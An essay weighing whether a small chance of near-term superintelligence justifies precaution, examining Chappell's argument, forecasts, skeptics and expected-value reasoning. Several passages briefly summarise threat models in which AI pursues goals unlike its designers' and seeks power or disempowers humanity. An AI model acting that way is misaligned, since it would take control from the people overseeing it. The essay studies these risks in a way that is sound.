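# AI Risk Might Arrive Soon: Does That Justify Precaution, and Why Are Skeptics Unpersuaded?

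## The argument and the terms it uses

The basic argument for AI safety is that artificial intelligence might become dangerous soon, and that the damage could be immense, even including human extinction. People should therefore take precautions now, although nobody has yet shown that the danger is real. The argument doesn't depend on predicting that dangerous AI is coming. It holds that a small chance is enough to justify precaution, and much of the dispute is over whether that can be right.

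Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, gave the argument its name and set it out in numbered premises. Chappell, an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Miami, posted it on 8 January 2026 to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He called it "ultra-minimal". In paraphrase, the premises are these:

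1. It is only a matter of time until humanity develops artificial superintelligence. Nothing in principle rules it out, and one should not assume that politics or society will prevent it. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it comes within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive its arrival.
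3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, humanity might gradually lose control of its own affairs, and this is a highly credible concern.
4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of human disempowerment or extinction. Such risks call for urgent investigation and for investment in precautions. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive easily counts as a risk of this kind.

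From these Chappell concludes that AI risk warrants urgent further investigation and precautionary measures.

Chappell does not define artificial superintelligence (ASI), which usually means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. The International AI Safety Report, quoted by a commenter under his post, describes AGI as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The commenters switch between the two terms, which matters for the probability estimates because a person could reasonably think AGI much more likely than ASI within any given decade.

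The argument depends more on the claim that ASI might arrive soon than on the first claim listed, that ASI is a matter of time. Someone who thinks humanity will probably never build ASI could still grant a 1% chance of it within ten years, and the rest of the argument would still hold. But the principle about neglect covers only near-term risks, so someone who is certain that ASI will come, but only in three centuries, could reject the conclusion.

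Chappell's 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, not the chance of catastrophe. He gives no figure for the chance of catastrophe if it does arrive, and says only that nobody can be confident of survival. The overall chance of catastrophe is the product of these two probabilities. If a person thinks ASI has a 1% chance of arriving within the decade, and a 10% chance of leading to disaster if it arrives, the chance of disaster by that route is 0.1%. In an earlier post, *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell put the chance of a global existential catastrophe this century, from all causes, at somewhere between 0.1% and 5%, leaned towards 1%, and admitted that these were "basically made-up numbers".

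Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Extinction is the obvious case. Disempowerment, the loss of humanity's control over its own future, also counts if it is permanent, which is why Chappell can group the two together.

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne summarize the usual reason for doubting that humanity could survive ASI. An AI with superhuman capacities could use them to pursue any sort of goal, and some goals might require the destruction of humanity. This could happen by accident or design, either because the AI's goals differ from ours or because somebody misuses it. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* assumes less about AI's goals. It argues that AI will probably change every part of life very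 fast, and that people find fast change hard to steer, especially when powerful states and companies want different things. The result could therefore be bad for humans. The post gives no probability and treats talk of exact figures as a distraction.

Both of these are arguments that disaster is possible. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* makes the stronger claim that humanity will be disempowered by 2100. This requires that somebody build powerful AI whose goals differ from its designers', that the AI be capable of taking power, and that it try to do so because power serves most goals it might have. A critic can answer this argument by rebutting any one of these claims. Chappell's argument is harder to answer, because Chappell can accept reasons to doubt that disaster will happen. The critic must either be confident that the chance of disaster is negligible or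 explain why a non-negligible chance may be ignored.

### What the conclusion covers

The conclusion is weaker than readers might expect from the alarming premises. In a footnote, Chappell leaves open what form the response should take and says he is addressing those "who claim not to view AI safety as worth discussing at all". He had seen other philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, and could not tell whether they thought the risk was negligible or thought it should be ignored even if it was not. He closes by asking which premise they reject.

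*X-Risk Agnosticism* is similarly moderate. Chappell imagines living near a nuclear power plant. He would want safety engineers on the site even though he would put the chance of a given reactor failing catastrophically in his lifetime below one in a thousand. He calls for a "non-trivial" but "non-maximal" amount of resources. He thinks spending 99.9% of the world's resources on existential risk would be fanatical and spending 0.001% would be imprudently low. Those figures are about five orders of magnitude apart, so agreeing with him settles very little about the budget.

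The phrase "precautionary measures" is just as broad. It covers anything people do to guard against a possible harm before anyone has shown the harm to be real or likely, including research grants and bans. It therefore helps to separate three conclusions that people often conflate: that AI risk deserves attention, that it deserves money, and that it justifies restricting AI development.

If the premises hold, they seem to be enough to conclude that scholars and officials should look into the matter, since doing so takes little effort.

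A case for spending money on the risk also needs a reason to think that the spending will help, and will help more than it would elsewhere. An AI researcher who comments under Chappell's post as fergusq denies both. He argues that the risk is not neglected, because companies, universities and some governments already take it seriously, and that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that does not exist. He thinks this holds even if one accepts the 1% figure. Chappell replied that he did not know enough about AI safety research to comment. David Mathers, who defends the argument in the same thread, thinks that society should probably spend something on the risk. He is unsure whether effective altruists should, and gives his own donations to animal welfare. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, puts the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million, but agrees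 that there should be some investigation and some precautions. He objects only to the word "urgent".

Restriction needs still more support, since it takes away whatever good the restricted technology would have done. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects society to regulate AI too heavily, as he believes it tends to do with new technologies, and he is reluctant to push it further in that direction. He calls this a personal bias, and it rests on a broad generalization about history. But someone who shares his reluctance can still think AI risk deserves study, and can consistently accept Chappell's first recommendation, investigation, while opposing every AI bill before a legislature.

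### Credence, expected value and uncertainty

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Somebody with a 1% credence that ASI will arrive within five years thinks it almost certainly will not. In his replies to fergusq, Chappell stresses that saying something will happen is very different from saying there is a credible chance of it.

We can't base a credence about ASI on past cases, because there are none. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell suggests spreading one's confidence over several ways of estimating the danger, such as reasoning from humanity's survival so far, deferring to experts, or weighing the arguments directly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a person gives 90% of her confidence to a model on which the risk is zero and 10% to a model on which the risk is 10%. Her overall credence in disaster is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. She could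 get well below that only by almost entirely dismissing the second model. The arithmetic is correct, but whether the second model deserves 10% is a separate question.

Expected value joins credences to stakes. One lists the possible outcomes of a choice, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where each p is the probability of an outcome and each v its value.

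A smoke alarm is a convenient example. Suppose that a household without one faces a 1 in 10,000 chance, over ten years, of a fire that kills somebody, and that it counts such a death as a loss of $10 million. The expected loss is $1,000. An alarm that halves the chance of death is worth $500 in expectation, so the household does well to buy one for $30, although it will almost certainly never need it. If the chance of a fatal fire were ten times smaller, the alarm would still be worth $50. The probability and the dollar figures are made up, but the halving is realistic. NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, a report from the American fire-safety association, gives a death rate per 1,000 reported fires in 2012–2016 that was more than twice as high in homes with no working alarm. (Those homes may have differed in other ways too, so perhaps not all of the gap is due to the alarms.)

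People put up with smoke alarms that also go off when somebody burns the toast. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this comparison to explain why the body's defences, such as pain, coughing and anxiety, so often respond when there is no danger. He limits the principle to cases where the response imposes little burden, a missed danger would do great harm, and the presence of danger is uncertain. Defenders of the basic argument can plausibly claim that the last two conditions hold. Whether the first holds depends on the response, and a research program meets it much more easily than a halt to AI development does.

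Chappell applies the same arithmetic to large stakes in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*. He argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, unless an opposite possibility cancels it out. Deciding whether to take a precaution also requires knowing how much it would reduce the risk. The household in the example could use decades of fire statistics to estimate how far an alarm cuts the chance of death, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI precautions.

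Decision theory describes that difference as one between decisions "under risk" and decisions "under uncertainty," but "risk" has more than one meaning. In "existential risk," it means an unwanted event that may or may not happen. In the technical usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes, people decide under risk when they know the relevant probabilities, and under uncertainty when they don't know them or know them only in part, as when a forecaster can say only that the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.4. Some writers reserve "ignorance" for cases where there is no information about probabilities. Strictly speaking, only textbook dice and coins give us decisions under risk. In practice, engineers treat some probabilities as known, such as the failure rate of a part with a long service record, and trust others less, such as an expert's guess about a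 new kind of part. The probabilities for smoke alarms are almost as well known as those for the part with a long record, while those for ASI are less certain than those for the new part, because engineers who estimate how often a new part will fail at least know what the part is.

Effective Altruism Concepts' *Risk and ignorance* lists three ways to choose without reliable probabilities. One can assign exact probabilities anyway, with little confidence in them, and calculate expected values as usual. One can use imprecise credences, such as a range. Or one can adopt a rule made for such cases, such as minimax regret, under which one picks the option that, at worst, falls least short of what would have turned out best. Chappell's "at least 1%" is a floor, so he does not have to defend an exact figure. But it is still a claim about probability, and someone who thinks no such claim is justified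 will not accept it merely because the number is small.

### The skeptic's reply

Anyone can say that any imagined technology might arrive soon and might be disastrous, so if this argument justifies precaution for AI, it justifies precaution for all of them. A probability gives people a reason to act only if it is based on evidence about the danger in question.

Thorstad (2025) made this kind of reply in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, two weeks before Chappell's post appeared. He criticized Chappell's earlier writing on expected value and, more broadly, longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now. Thorstad objected to writers who assign a "nontrivial" probability to a bold claim without offering substantial new evidence for it. Chappell answered in the comments that this misdescribed what he was doing,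 and that people may reasonably start from different views about what is plausible.

The two sides could disagree about several things. They may differ over how probable dangerous AI is in the coming decade, and whether 1% is a cautious minimum or a baseless number. They may also differ over whether anything about AI sets it apart from the other dangers one could name. They may disagree about how much precautions would cost, since insurance can be worth buying at one price and not at another. Someone who distrusts expected value when the probability estimates are this poor may accept every number and still reject the conclusion. The two sides may also disagree about when to act. Someone who grants that the danger is real may still expect precautions to work better once engineers know what kind of system they are guarding against, while someone else may fear that by then it will be too late.

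## From "might arrive soon" to a probability

People use the word "might" for claims of very different strength. Someone who says that ASI might arrive within a decade may mean only that no law of nature forbids it. She may mean that nobody can rule it out on present evidence, or that it has a chance worth acting on, such as Chappell's "at least 1%" within five years.

The claim that human-level AI is possible needs the least support. Brains are physical systems, so it would be surprising if no machine could ever match or exceed them. But this argument is as consistent with such a machine arriving in the year 3000 as in the next decade.

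Showing that nobody can rule out ASI within the decade requires examining the evidence and finding it inconclusive. But that finding doesn't establish a minimum probability. Nobody can rule out that a given lottery ticket will win the jackpot, even though its chance may be one in a hundred million.

Chappell bases his 1% figure on the claim that nobody can be confident that ASI is more than a decade away. Whether that claim supports the figure depends on how high a probability confidence requires. If it requires 95%, anyone who isn't confident must give ASI more than a 5% chance of arriving within the decade. If it requires 99.9%, someone could put the chance at only 0.2%, and so reject Chappell's figure, without being confident that ASI is more than a decade away. The 1% figure therefore needs a separate argument.

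### Ignorance alone gives no number

A person with no idea when ASI will arrive might treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference, and the probability it gives depends on how she lists the possibilities. If the list is "this decade" and "not this decade", this decade gets 50%. If she lists ten decades, starting with this one, it gets 10%, and if she lists a hundred, it gets 1%. The probability changes even though she has learned nothing new about AI. The two longer lists also assume that ASI will arrive at some point in the period they cover, which she doesn't know.

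In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander (2023) recommends assigning 50% to a statement about which one is totally uncertain, such as "are bloxors greeblic?" The rule is harmless for a single nonsense question, but it fails for dates. If we assign 50% to each of the claims that ASI will first arrive in the 2030s, in the 2040s and in the 2050s, three incompatible outcomes have a total probability of 150%. Alexander's main point is that anyone who gives a different figure must be relying on some evidence and should say what it is. He is right, and this applies to people who say 1% as much as to people who say one in a million.

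The commenter fergusq also spreads the chance of ASI over all possible decades. He says the chance for each decade is "way less than 1%" and that only evidence could raise it. For every decade to fall below 1%, either the decades must span more than a thousand years or ASI must be unlikely ever to arrive. He may believe one of these, but neither follows from ignorance about when ASI will arrive.

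### Arguments for a non-negligible figure

Chappell replies to fergusq that ASI is much more likely in a decade that has already seen progress that surprised almost everyone, and in which a fair number of experts expect more, than it is before any such signs or centuries after them. He imagines a list, drawn up at the end of history, of the hundred greatest breakthrough periods in computer science before ASI, and says it would be incredible to deny the present a place on it. If ASI were equally likely to follow each of the hundred, the chance of it following the present one would be 1%. This still spreads the probability evenly, over breakthroughs instead of decades, but it at least uses something we know about AI.

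fergusq thinks the recent progress is shallower than it looks. Neural networks and the main methods for training them are old, and he counts only one major innovation in the past decade, the transformer architecture of 2017 on which today's language models run. He also quotes Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could do. A century passed before engineers built ENIAC, the first general-purpose digital computer. Chappell replies that Lovelace should probably have thought continued rapid progress unusually likely in her time, compared with other decades. She could have thought so, he adds, and still been about 99% sure that it would soon hit an obstacle. That would have left the 1% he is asking for.

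By the end of the exchange, fergusq says it all comes down to whether present technology is relevant to ASI, and he thinks it isn't, because current models can't assess their own abilities and efficiently learn the missing ones. We can put a rough number on how sure he has to be. Suppose that ASI would have a 20% chance of arriving this decade if present methods were on the right track, and almost none otherwise. To stay below 1%, he must be more than 95% sure that they are on the wrong track. An expert can be that sure of a technical judgment, but David Mathers asks why anyone would be so sure on a hard question where other informed people disagree. (How far their disagreement counts as evidence is a separate matter.)

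Mathers also makes his own estimate, for AGI instead of ASI. He supposes a 25% chance of AGI in the next hundred years, which is 2.5% per decade if spread evenly, and divides the coming decade's share by five to be cautious. That leaves 0.5%, which he thinks is still worth worrying about, given the consequences. It is half of Chappell's figure, even though AGI is easier to reach than ASI and the period is twice as long. The weak point is the 25%. Mathers supports it with general considerations, such as how fast aviation developed between 1900 and 1960 and the trillions of dollars that companies are going to spend on AI, and he concedes that it may be much too high. Someone who starts from 1% per century would get 0.02% by the same steps.

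In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell spreads credence over several ways of judging the danger, so his method relies less on any single estimate. Some of them suggest a high risk: earlier hominids fared badly once a more intelligent competitor appeared, and the silence of the galaxy may mean that something usually destroys civilizations before they spread. A high estimate can raise the average considerably even if it is given little credence, while a very low one adds little or nothing. He concludes that no single objection is likely to bring the average close to zero.

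That depends on using a simple average. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on AI forecasting, warns that "means are misleading" when estimates range over several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was 1.6%, but he preferred to show the whole distribution, in which the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. Some forecasters instead combine estimates with the geometric mean of the odds, which gives low estimates more weight. For estimates of 10% and 0.001%, the simple average is about 5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 0.1%. In the forum discussion of the essay, one contributor thought there were sound reasons to use the geometric mean by default but granted that there was also a reasonable case for the simple average.

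The simple average is right for Chappell's purpose. He is a single person who is unsure which of several models is correct, so the rules of probability require him to weight each model's answer by his credence in that model and add up the results. The geometric mean is a proposal for merging the opinions of different people. A skeptic can still object that one of Chappell's models deserves no weight. Chappell offers reasons for including each model, but he has no method for setting the weights.

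### The chance of arrival and the chance of catastrophe

So far these figures mix two different events: Chappell's 1% and Mathers's 0.5% are for arrival, while *X-Risk Agnosticism* and Bates estimate the chance of a disaster. In full, the two are connected as follows, where A is the arrival of ASI, C is catastrophe, and the vertical bar means "given":

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)

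The first product covers the route that worries Chappell. The second covers disasters that happen without ASI, for instance when someone uses a weaker system to make a weapon.

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts for figures that fit a formula like this. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, along with "superforecasters", who have excellent records on other questions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June on the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of all living people die within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly, to the point where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

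Suppose a person gives rapid progress by 2030 a 10% chance (an invented figure) and treats every other case as slow. Her total risk is then 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.08%, or about 0.17%. Over two-fifths of that comes from the slow case, and if she ruled out rapid progress entirely, her total would still be 0.08%. By 2100 the experts' figures rise to 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, but "slow" describes only the years up to 2030, so the 2% includes the danger from powerful AI that arrives later.

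The formula also applies to Vasco Grilo's guess that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is one in ten million. If he accepted a 1% chance of ASI within the decade, he would have to think that ASI, if it arrived, had at most a one in 100,000 chance of causing extinction in that time. He could instead think ASI far less likely than 1%, but he doesn't say which he believes. He says he knows of no quantitative empirical modelling that suggests a higher figure, but he cites none for his own. His estimate also covers a much narrower event than the others, since a catastrophe can kill a tenth of humanity without causing extinction, and Chappell's worry includes a loss of control in which nobody dies.

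### Radical uncertainty

Other critics refuse to give a probability. Cowen (2023), an economist, argued in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels. He wrote that the right attitude to predictions of existential risk is "radical agnosticism", the view that "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He suspects that people talk themselves into pessimism because destruction is much easier to describe than how a society might adapt.

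This essay provoked Alexander's post, which accuses Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", or inferring from "we have no idea what will happen" that "it will be fine". Alexander imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. People would have no idea what to expect, and they wouldn't find that reassuring.

Alexander considers several ways to repair the argument and finds a problem with each. The first is that major inventions have never killed everybody, so the base rate is near zero, but one could equally say that more intelligent hominids have always displaced their predecessors, so the base rate is near 100%. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, but by that reasoning one could make the starship safer by thinking up more things the aliens might want. The third is that a claim has no probability until somebody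 proves it, but that rule would have justified doctors who said early in 2020 that there was "no evidence" of human-to-human spread of the coronavirus and told people to relax.

These replies rebut any attempt to infer a low probability from ignorance. Cowen's phrase about specific scenarios does invite the counting mistake, since "humans lose control of AI" covers a large family of scenarios, and many small probabilities can add up to a large one. His warning about detailed stories is better, because each extra step in a story about how AI takes over makes the story less likely, even while making it more vivid.

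Much of Cowen's case doesn't depend on probability, though. He expects AI to bring serious upheaval as well as good. But he thinks that the stability Americans are used to will end with or without AI, that intelligent machines could help with other existential risks, and that if America waited, China might take the lead. These are claims about the drawbacks of the alternatives, and the charge of fallacy doesn't apply to them. He also accepts at least one precaution, since he supports and has helped to fund work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

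His agnosticism is just as much a problem for high estimates. Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%. He says he has thought about the question a lot, but his post doesn't show how he reached that number, and a reader who takes radical uncertainty seriously has no reason to prefer 33% to 3%.

### Can governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments acting on such forecasts, though not to forecasting as an academic exercise. They think a state must justify limiting people's freedom, and that an unexplained hunch doesn't do so. Their example is rules against releasing AI models openly, which would burden identifiable people and companies for a speculative benefit.

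They then go through the ways a forecaster might justify a figure. Car insurers use past accidents among similar drivers, but human extinction through AI has no such reference class. They say the extinction of animals and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and can estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

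That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the group ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Few participants changed their estimates much, although the organizers paid them for persuading others.

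Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that track records can't readily show whose estimates of rare risks to believe. Forecaster F always knows and states the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, and so rates a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times too high. The logarithmic scoring rule scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under this rule, F's average advantage is tiny, on the order of 0.01², because the two differ only on rare events. Luck makes the scores vary far more than that from one question to the next. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. Under the Brier score, another common rule, F would need about a trillion.

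Their conclusion that such an error is undetectable is too strong, because their calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, their scores would differ only where G's floor matters, and most of the luck would cancel out. By a rough calculation with the logarithmic rule, detecting the error would then take about 100,000 questions, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. But nobody has a thousand settled questions about catastrophes that resemble this one. A commenter on Chappell's post makes a related complaint that if the decade passes without AGI, a person who said 2% and a person who said 0.002% can both claim to have been right.

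Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also pushes estimates up, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens.

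*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends using probabilities for rare and unprecedented events, including in policy. Hickman disclosed working for Metaculus, a website where people make and score forecasts. He or she argues that probabilities let us track who predicts AI progress accurately and can complement scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones are useful because they can soon be checked. Hickman's first point is sound for such forecasts, but it does little to support forecasts of extinction.

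A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a harder objection. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and the reader asks how they know that if nobody can estimate the risk. They also recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks whether the policies shouldn't also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor fall back on placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for restrictions, but it doesn't show that the probability is low, and it is a weaker argument against funding research.

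Another reader points out that nobody has said what these probabilities assume about precautions. We can state the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, but AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems controllable as a normal part of building a product that works. A 5% chance of catastrophe might mean 5% after all the safety work people will probably do, or 5% without it. Anyone deciding on a precaution needs to know the difference between the risk with that work and the risk without it. We could ask forecasters for both figures, but good answers may be hard to get. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such systems about a year earlier on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", they did significantly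 worse.

### The latest forecasts

The best-known forecasts of arrival describe different events, and some don't specify an event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how its panel answered a question about AGI in April and May. The research group AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. The Hungarian business site Portfolio summarized the findings in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone score the AGI 2027 prediction?"), compares the Forecasting Research Institute's panel with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and with the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*. Inc. Russia reported in late November 2026 that Shane Legg,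 a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his estimate from 50%.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most panelists agree that a commercial AI system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median year 2050 |
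| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts (Portfolio) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| The same researchers (Portfolio) | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 (Lee) | AI can take over the coding at an AI company | 2028 |
| Metaculus users, as of 2024 (Narayanan and Kapoor) | AI matches humans on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science | 96% before 2040 |
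| Shane Legg, November 2026 (Inc. Russia) | AGI, with no definition in the report | 65% by 2028 |
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 (Lee) | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |

The panel's median year of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The experts put a quarter of their conditional probability before the end of 2039, which comes to about 20% overall. Both results are approximate because they come from multiplying medians from separate questions. Someone who accepts these figures but gives AGI less than a 1% chance in the next ten years would have to put nearly all of that 20% in the last three or four years before 2040. These estimates are for AGI rather than ASI, though the definition of AGI is demanding.

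In the AI Impacts survey, the two wordings give dates 56 years apart, 2042 for tasks and 2098 for jobs, although machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. The survey doesn't fully explain the gap, so anyone who quotes 2042 should also quote 2098. Only 10% of the people invited replied, and the survey reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

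Definitions matter as much on Metaculus. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% but think that passing exams is very weak evidence of what AI can do in the world. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds the site's AGI definition both too strict, because robotics lags behind, and too loose, because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. It adds that Metaculus users seem to be unusually interested in AI.

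Forecasters have also moved their AGI dates in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, including Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, who moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. It reports that everyone it tracks who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

Recent results suggest that many forecasts were too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd was scoring his own forecasts too, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the panel's results point the same way. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would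 complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the testing organization METR had already published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Narayanan and Kapoor advise readers who trust any of these estimates to prefer the forecasting experts to the AI experts, which now looks like poor advice for arrival dates.

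Even so, a median forecast does not mean that experts agree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. It also found that most of the forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads.

We can't yet test estimates of catastrophe in the same way, because none has reached its target date. The AI Impacts researchers gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18% to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to Portfolio. The panel's figures of 2% and 10% by 2100 are for mass death, so we can't use either group's estimates to check the other's. The AI Impacts median had been 5% a year earlier. Researchers saw AI improve a good deal during that year, which is a reason to expect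 powerful systems sooner but much weaker evidence about how likely those systems are to be disastrous.

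## The objection that the argument fits any imaginable risk

Since nobody can yet check an estimate of catastrophe, a skeptic may wonder how much of the basic argument depends on facts about AI at all. One way to find out is to take AI out of the argument, put some other conceivable catastrophe in its place, and see whether the conclusion still seems to follow. With the details removed, the argument looks like this:

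1. X might happen within ten years, and nobody can be confident that it won't.
2. If X happens, nobody can be confident that humanity will survive it.
3. Credible near-term risks of human extinction call for urgent investigation and for precautions.
4. So X calls for urgent investigation and for precautions.

The same argument would apply to an invasion by a hostile alien fleet. An invasion is physically possible, nobody can prove that no fleet is on its way, and aliens who could cross interstellar space could presumably destroy us. The argument would also apply to the revenge of a deity whom people have unknowingly offended. Governments should then start paying for space defences and for research into how to avoid offending gods. Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion, so something seems to be wrong with the argument.

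David Mathers acknowledges this worry in the thread under Chappell's post, where another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, draws a comparison with religion. Hinduism has about 1.2 billion followers, who Bouchard says include far more professors and scientists than believe in near-term AGI, and the stakes are very large if it is true. Bouchard asks whether we should therefore give it more than a 1% chance of being the correct theory of metaphysics and morality. The comparison is meant to challenge the idea that we should take near-term AGI seriously because many intelligent people do. Mathers replies that supernatural claims conflict fairly directly with a basic scientific worldview, and that the claim that AGI is near does not. That reply may rule out a deity, but it doesn't rule out hostile aliens, which would break no known law of physics.

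### What the objection can show

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something plainly false. In the eleventh century, Anselm argued that God must exist because the greatest conceivable being would be less great if it didn't. A monk named Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists. Many readers conclude from this example that Anselm made a mistake, but philosophers still disagree about what it was.

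The alien fleet objection has the same limitation. It suggests that a premise is false, that the rule in the third premise is too broad, or that the argument leaves out a condition that AI meets and the fleet doesn't, but it doesn't show which. It also doesn't show that AI is safe, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

The objection also works only if the substituted premises have as much support as the originals. In Chappell's own version, ASI has at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years, and his rule covers only "credible" risks. Almost nobody would give an alien landing 1%, so the alien version has a false premise and he needn't accept its conclusion. The objection does defeat one defense of the 1%, that nobody can be confident ASI won't come, because the same could be said of the aliens. If the 1% depends instead on evidence about AI, the defender has to produce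 that evidence, and the argument assumes more than it first appeared to. Scott Alexander's story of the alien starship includes evidence of this kind, since the astronomers had already seen the ship.

### Mere possibility arguments

The fullest analysis of such reasoning comes from an older dispute about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the Swedish philosopher Hansson (2005) described critics who feared brain implants that control behaviour and self-replicating machines that might replace the human race. Enthusiasts hoped for cheap solar energy and the revival of frozen corpses. Nobody knew whether any of this was feasible. The usual methods of risk analysis helped little, because engineers had developed them for well-defined dangers such as a bomb exploding by accident. Hansson noticed that each side recognized the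 uncertainty in the other's predictions but played down the uncertainty in its own.

He calls an argument a "mere possibility argument" if it draws a practical conclusion from the bare possibility of a consequence. In the negative version, A should not happen because it can lead to B, which should not happen; in the positive version, A should happen because B should. Someone could use the negative version to reject nanotechnology research because it can lead to mind control, or the positive version to support it because it can lead to a device that clears blocked arteries.

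Hansson doesn't reject all such arguments. Suppose that a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him to stop, because it might be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should still put it down. Compare someone who wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to the right organ, because they might turn out to be toxic after years of use. This is much less persuasive, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do. The visitor gives up nothing by putting the pistol down. (One could add that the pistol isn't a pure case of mere possibility. People know that pistols kill, and that people have shot themselves with pistols they thought were empty.)

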